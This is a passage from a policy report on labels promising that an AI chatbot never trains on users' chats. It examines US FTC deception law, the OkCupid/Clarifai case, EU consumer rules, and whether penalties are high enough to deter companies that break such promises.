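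Buyers sometimes accept such limits. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder and a non-profit won the auction at $305 million and agreed to new limits on the use of customers' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). But the winner was an unusual buyer. A company that wanted chats mainly as training data would presumably offer less if it couldn't train on them, which would leave less money for creditors.

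The safest approach is for a company to hold little user data when it is sold. Under Anthropic's terms, a new owner would generally find about a month of deleted chats from a user who had refused training, but up to five years of data from one who had agreed. A labelling scheme could require companies to delete chats promptly, though users who like to reread old conversations would lose them.

### Broken promises under US law

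No US federal law generally prohibits a company from training on its users' chats. The Federal Trade Commission relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so a seller can break the law by forgetting about one of its vendors.

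The commission applied this to AI in two warnings in early 2024. The January warning addressed companies that host models for others. Inside Privacy notes that these companies can face action for omitting important facts about data use as well as for misstating them. The February warning, FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), addressed quiet changes to terms of service. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes its statement that a business that collects data under one set of commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments". According to Mondaq, a company must actively tell new and existing customers about such a change and must not apply it retroactively.

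A company can therefore legally drop a no-training promise if it gives proper notice and doesn't train on the old chats. The earlier cases behind the warning also involved small payments. In 2004 Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, settled charges that it had rented out customers' information after promising not to, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. In 2023 the genetic testing company 1Health paid $75,000 in a case that included a retroactive change to its privacy policy.

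The commission has since withdrawn much of its guidance from those years, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), but Section 5 hasn't changed. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a commission that is less willing to restrict AI tools but still pursues false claims about them, so it could still act against a false absence label.

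The closest case to a false no-training label involves the dating app OkCupid. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid's founders had invested in the AI company Clarifai, whose chief executive emailed one of them in September 2014 to ask for large sets of users' photos. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with information about users' locations and demographics, without a contract or any limits on use. Its privacy policy had promised users a chance to opt out before it shared their personal data with any company outside certain categories. Clarifai fit none of those categories, and users had no chance to opt out.

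The complaint also alleges that OkCupid spent years denying the transfer, telling users who asked about Clarifai that any suggestion it had released their information was false. Biometric Update reports that the commission had to go to court in 2022 to get documents. The commission filed its complaint on 30 March 2026, more than 11 years after the transfer.

OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which needed a judge's signature to take effect, lasts 20 years and prohibits the companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. For ten years, they must keep records and report changes such as a sale or bankruptcy within 14 days. The order also covers a successor to the dating service. It does not require the companies to pay a fine,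 issue refunds, or delete the photos or any model trained on them.

The order doesn't require OkCupid to keep its original promise either. A future owner could share users' photos with an AI company without breaching the order, as long as the owner described the practice truthfully. Deception law can require a seller's statements to match its conduct, but the seller can comply by changing the statements.

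OkCupid paid nothing over the claim that it had handed over people's private data, partly because of a Supreme Court decision. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Rules FTC Cannot Obtain Monetary Relief Under Section 13(b)* (2021) explains that the part of the law the commission later used against OkCupid allows it to seek an injunction but not repayment. The commission can seek money in other ways, and settlements can include it. DiResta describes a media company that agreed to pay $880,000 over "Active Listening", a service that claimed to target adverts using people's private conversations, even though, according to the commission, it never listened to anyone and just resold email lists.

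A repeat offence would be riskier. The civil penalty for breaking one of the commission's own final orders is $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq. OkCupid's order would come from a federal court, which could punish a breach as contempt. But neither threat deters the first violation, which a new label has to prevent.

The commission's best remedy for secret training is probably to make the company delete the model, since that removes what the company gained. It used this remedy against the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and the weight-loss company WW in 2022, as ML Strategies recounts. The remedy would be much harder to use against a large chatbot. A regulator might hesitate to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because its training data included a few thousand chats. In its 2025 AI plan, the government also told the commission to review past orders that "unduly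 burden AI innovation". And if a case takes 11 years, the company will have retired the model long before the case ends.

In *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises companies to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they are sure the statement is true and will stay true until the next policy update. Lawyers for honest label applicants will probably give the same advice, and would find a label tied to a version and a date easier to accept.

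### Withdrawing the mark and going to court

A scheme owner can act much faster than a regulator, because its contract with sellers can let it suspend a label within days of a failed test and withdraw it after an appeal. A seller that keeps using the mark after that infringes a trademark as well as misleading buyers. But the scheme owner has to be willing to act against companies that pay its fees, and TRUSTe seldom was. Even when a mark is withdrawn, the seller loses only its future label premium and keeps whatever it has already learned from users' chats.

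Users can sue too. Because the FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue, they usually do so under state consumer law or for breach of contract. Greenberg Traurig lists class actions and suits by state attorneys general among the other routes to compensation. After the OkCupid settlement, a law firm announced it was investigating claims for the app's users.

Such suits can produce far larger sums than the commission does. In September 2025 a federal jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data from people who had switched off a tracking setting. That was roughly $4.30 for each of the approximately 98 million class members, and Google said it would appeal. But users can't sue over training they never find out about. Many companies' terms also require customers to bring claims individually before a private arbitrator, which few people would do for $4.

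### Which EU rules cover an AI label

The EU's main law on misleading marketing, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers AI products as it does any other product. A 2024 amendment, which has applied since 27 September 2026, added stricter rules on labels, but some of them concern only green or social claims.

| EU rule | Does it cover a "never trains on your data" badge? |
|---|---|
| No displaying a trust mark without authorisation | Yes |
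| No claiming a body's approval while breaking its terms | Yes |
| No presenting a legal requirement as a special feature | Yes |
| No hiding that an update will make a digital product work worse | Yes, if losing the protection counts as working worse |
| No sustainability label without outside certification or a public authority behind it | Probably not |
| Claims about future performance need a public plan that an independent expert checks | No, only environmental claims |

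The second rule suits absence labels particularly well. If a certifier approves an assistant and the seller then starts training on chats, the seller breaks the rule by continuing to advertise the approval.

The fifth rule stops a company in the EU from awarding itself a green leaf for an efficient fridge, but it doesn't stop one from awarding itself a "never trains" badge, provided the claim isn't misleading. The rule covers labels about "environmental or social characteristics", and the amendment gives respect for human rights as an example of a social characteristic. Since privacy is a fundamental right in the EU, a consumer group could argue that a privacy badge counts. That argument seems weak, because the amendment's examples mostly concern workers and others affected by how a company makes its products. Applying the last rule to AI would also be valuable, since "we will not train on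 your data" is a claim about the future that companies can currently make without publishing a plan.

Under EU contract law, if a seller changes a digital service in a way that makes it noticeably worse for the consumer, the consumer can generally cancel without charge within 30 days, unless the seller lets them keep the old version. Losing a no-training promise is less certain to count as such a change than losing a feature, so a label's own rules should explicitly grant the right to cancel.

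When authorities jointly pursue a violation that spans several countries, national law must set the maximum consumer-protection fine at no less than 4 percent of the company's turnover in those countries. Training on personal data without a legal basis can also break the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Actual fines are usually far lower than these maximums.

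### Whether the penalties deter

US penalties are too small to deter a dishonest seller. The seller in the earlier example gained $3 per user and had a 10 percent chance of exposure. Under the cheating condition, it would have to lose at least $30 per user if exposed, which means a penalty of at least $15 on top of its $15 label premium. The Google verdict came to about $4.30 per user, and the OkCupid order included no payment. European fines could be large enough to deter a company with high turnover, but only if regulators discover the training and set the fine close to the maximum.

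A scheme owner could fill some of this gap by requiring sellers, in its own contract, to refund all subscription fees for the period when the label was false. At $20 a month, a year of refunds comes to $240 per user. Courts tend to be more willing to enforce a refund than an arbitrary fine in a private contract. The deposit or insurance suggested earlier could cover sellers that go bankrupt. Users of free versions, who have no fees to get back, would need a separate fixed payment.
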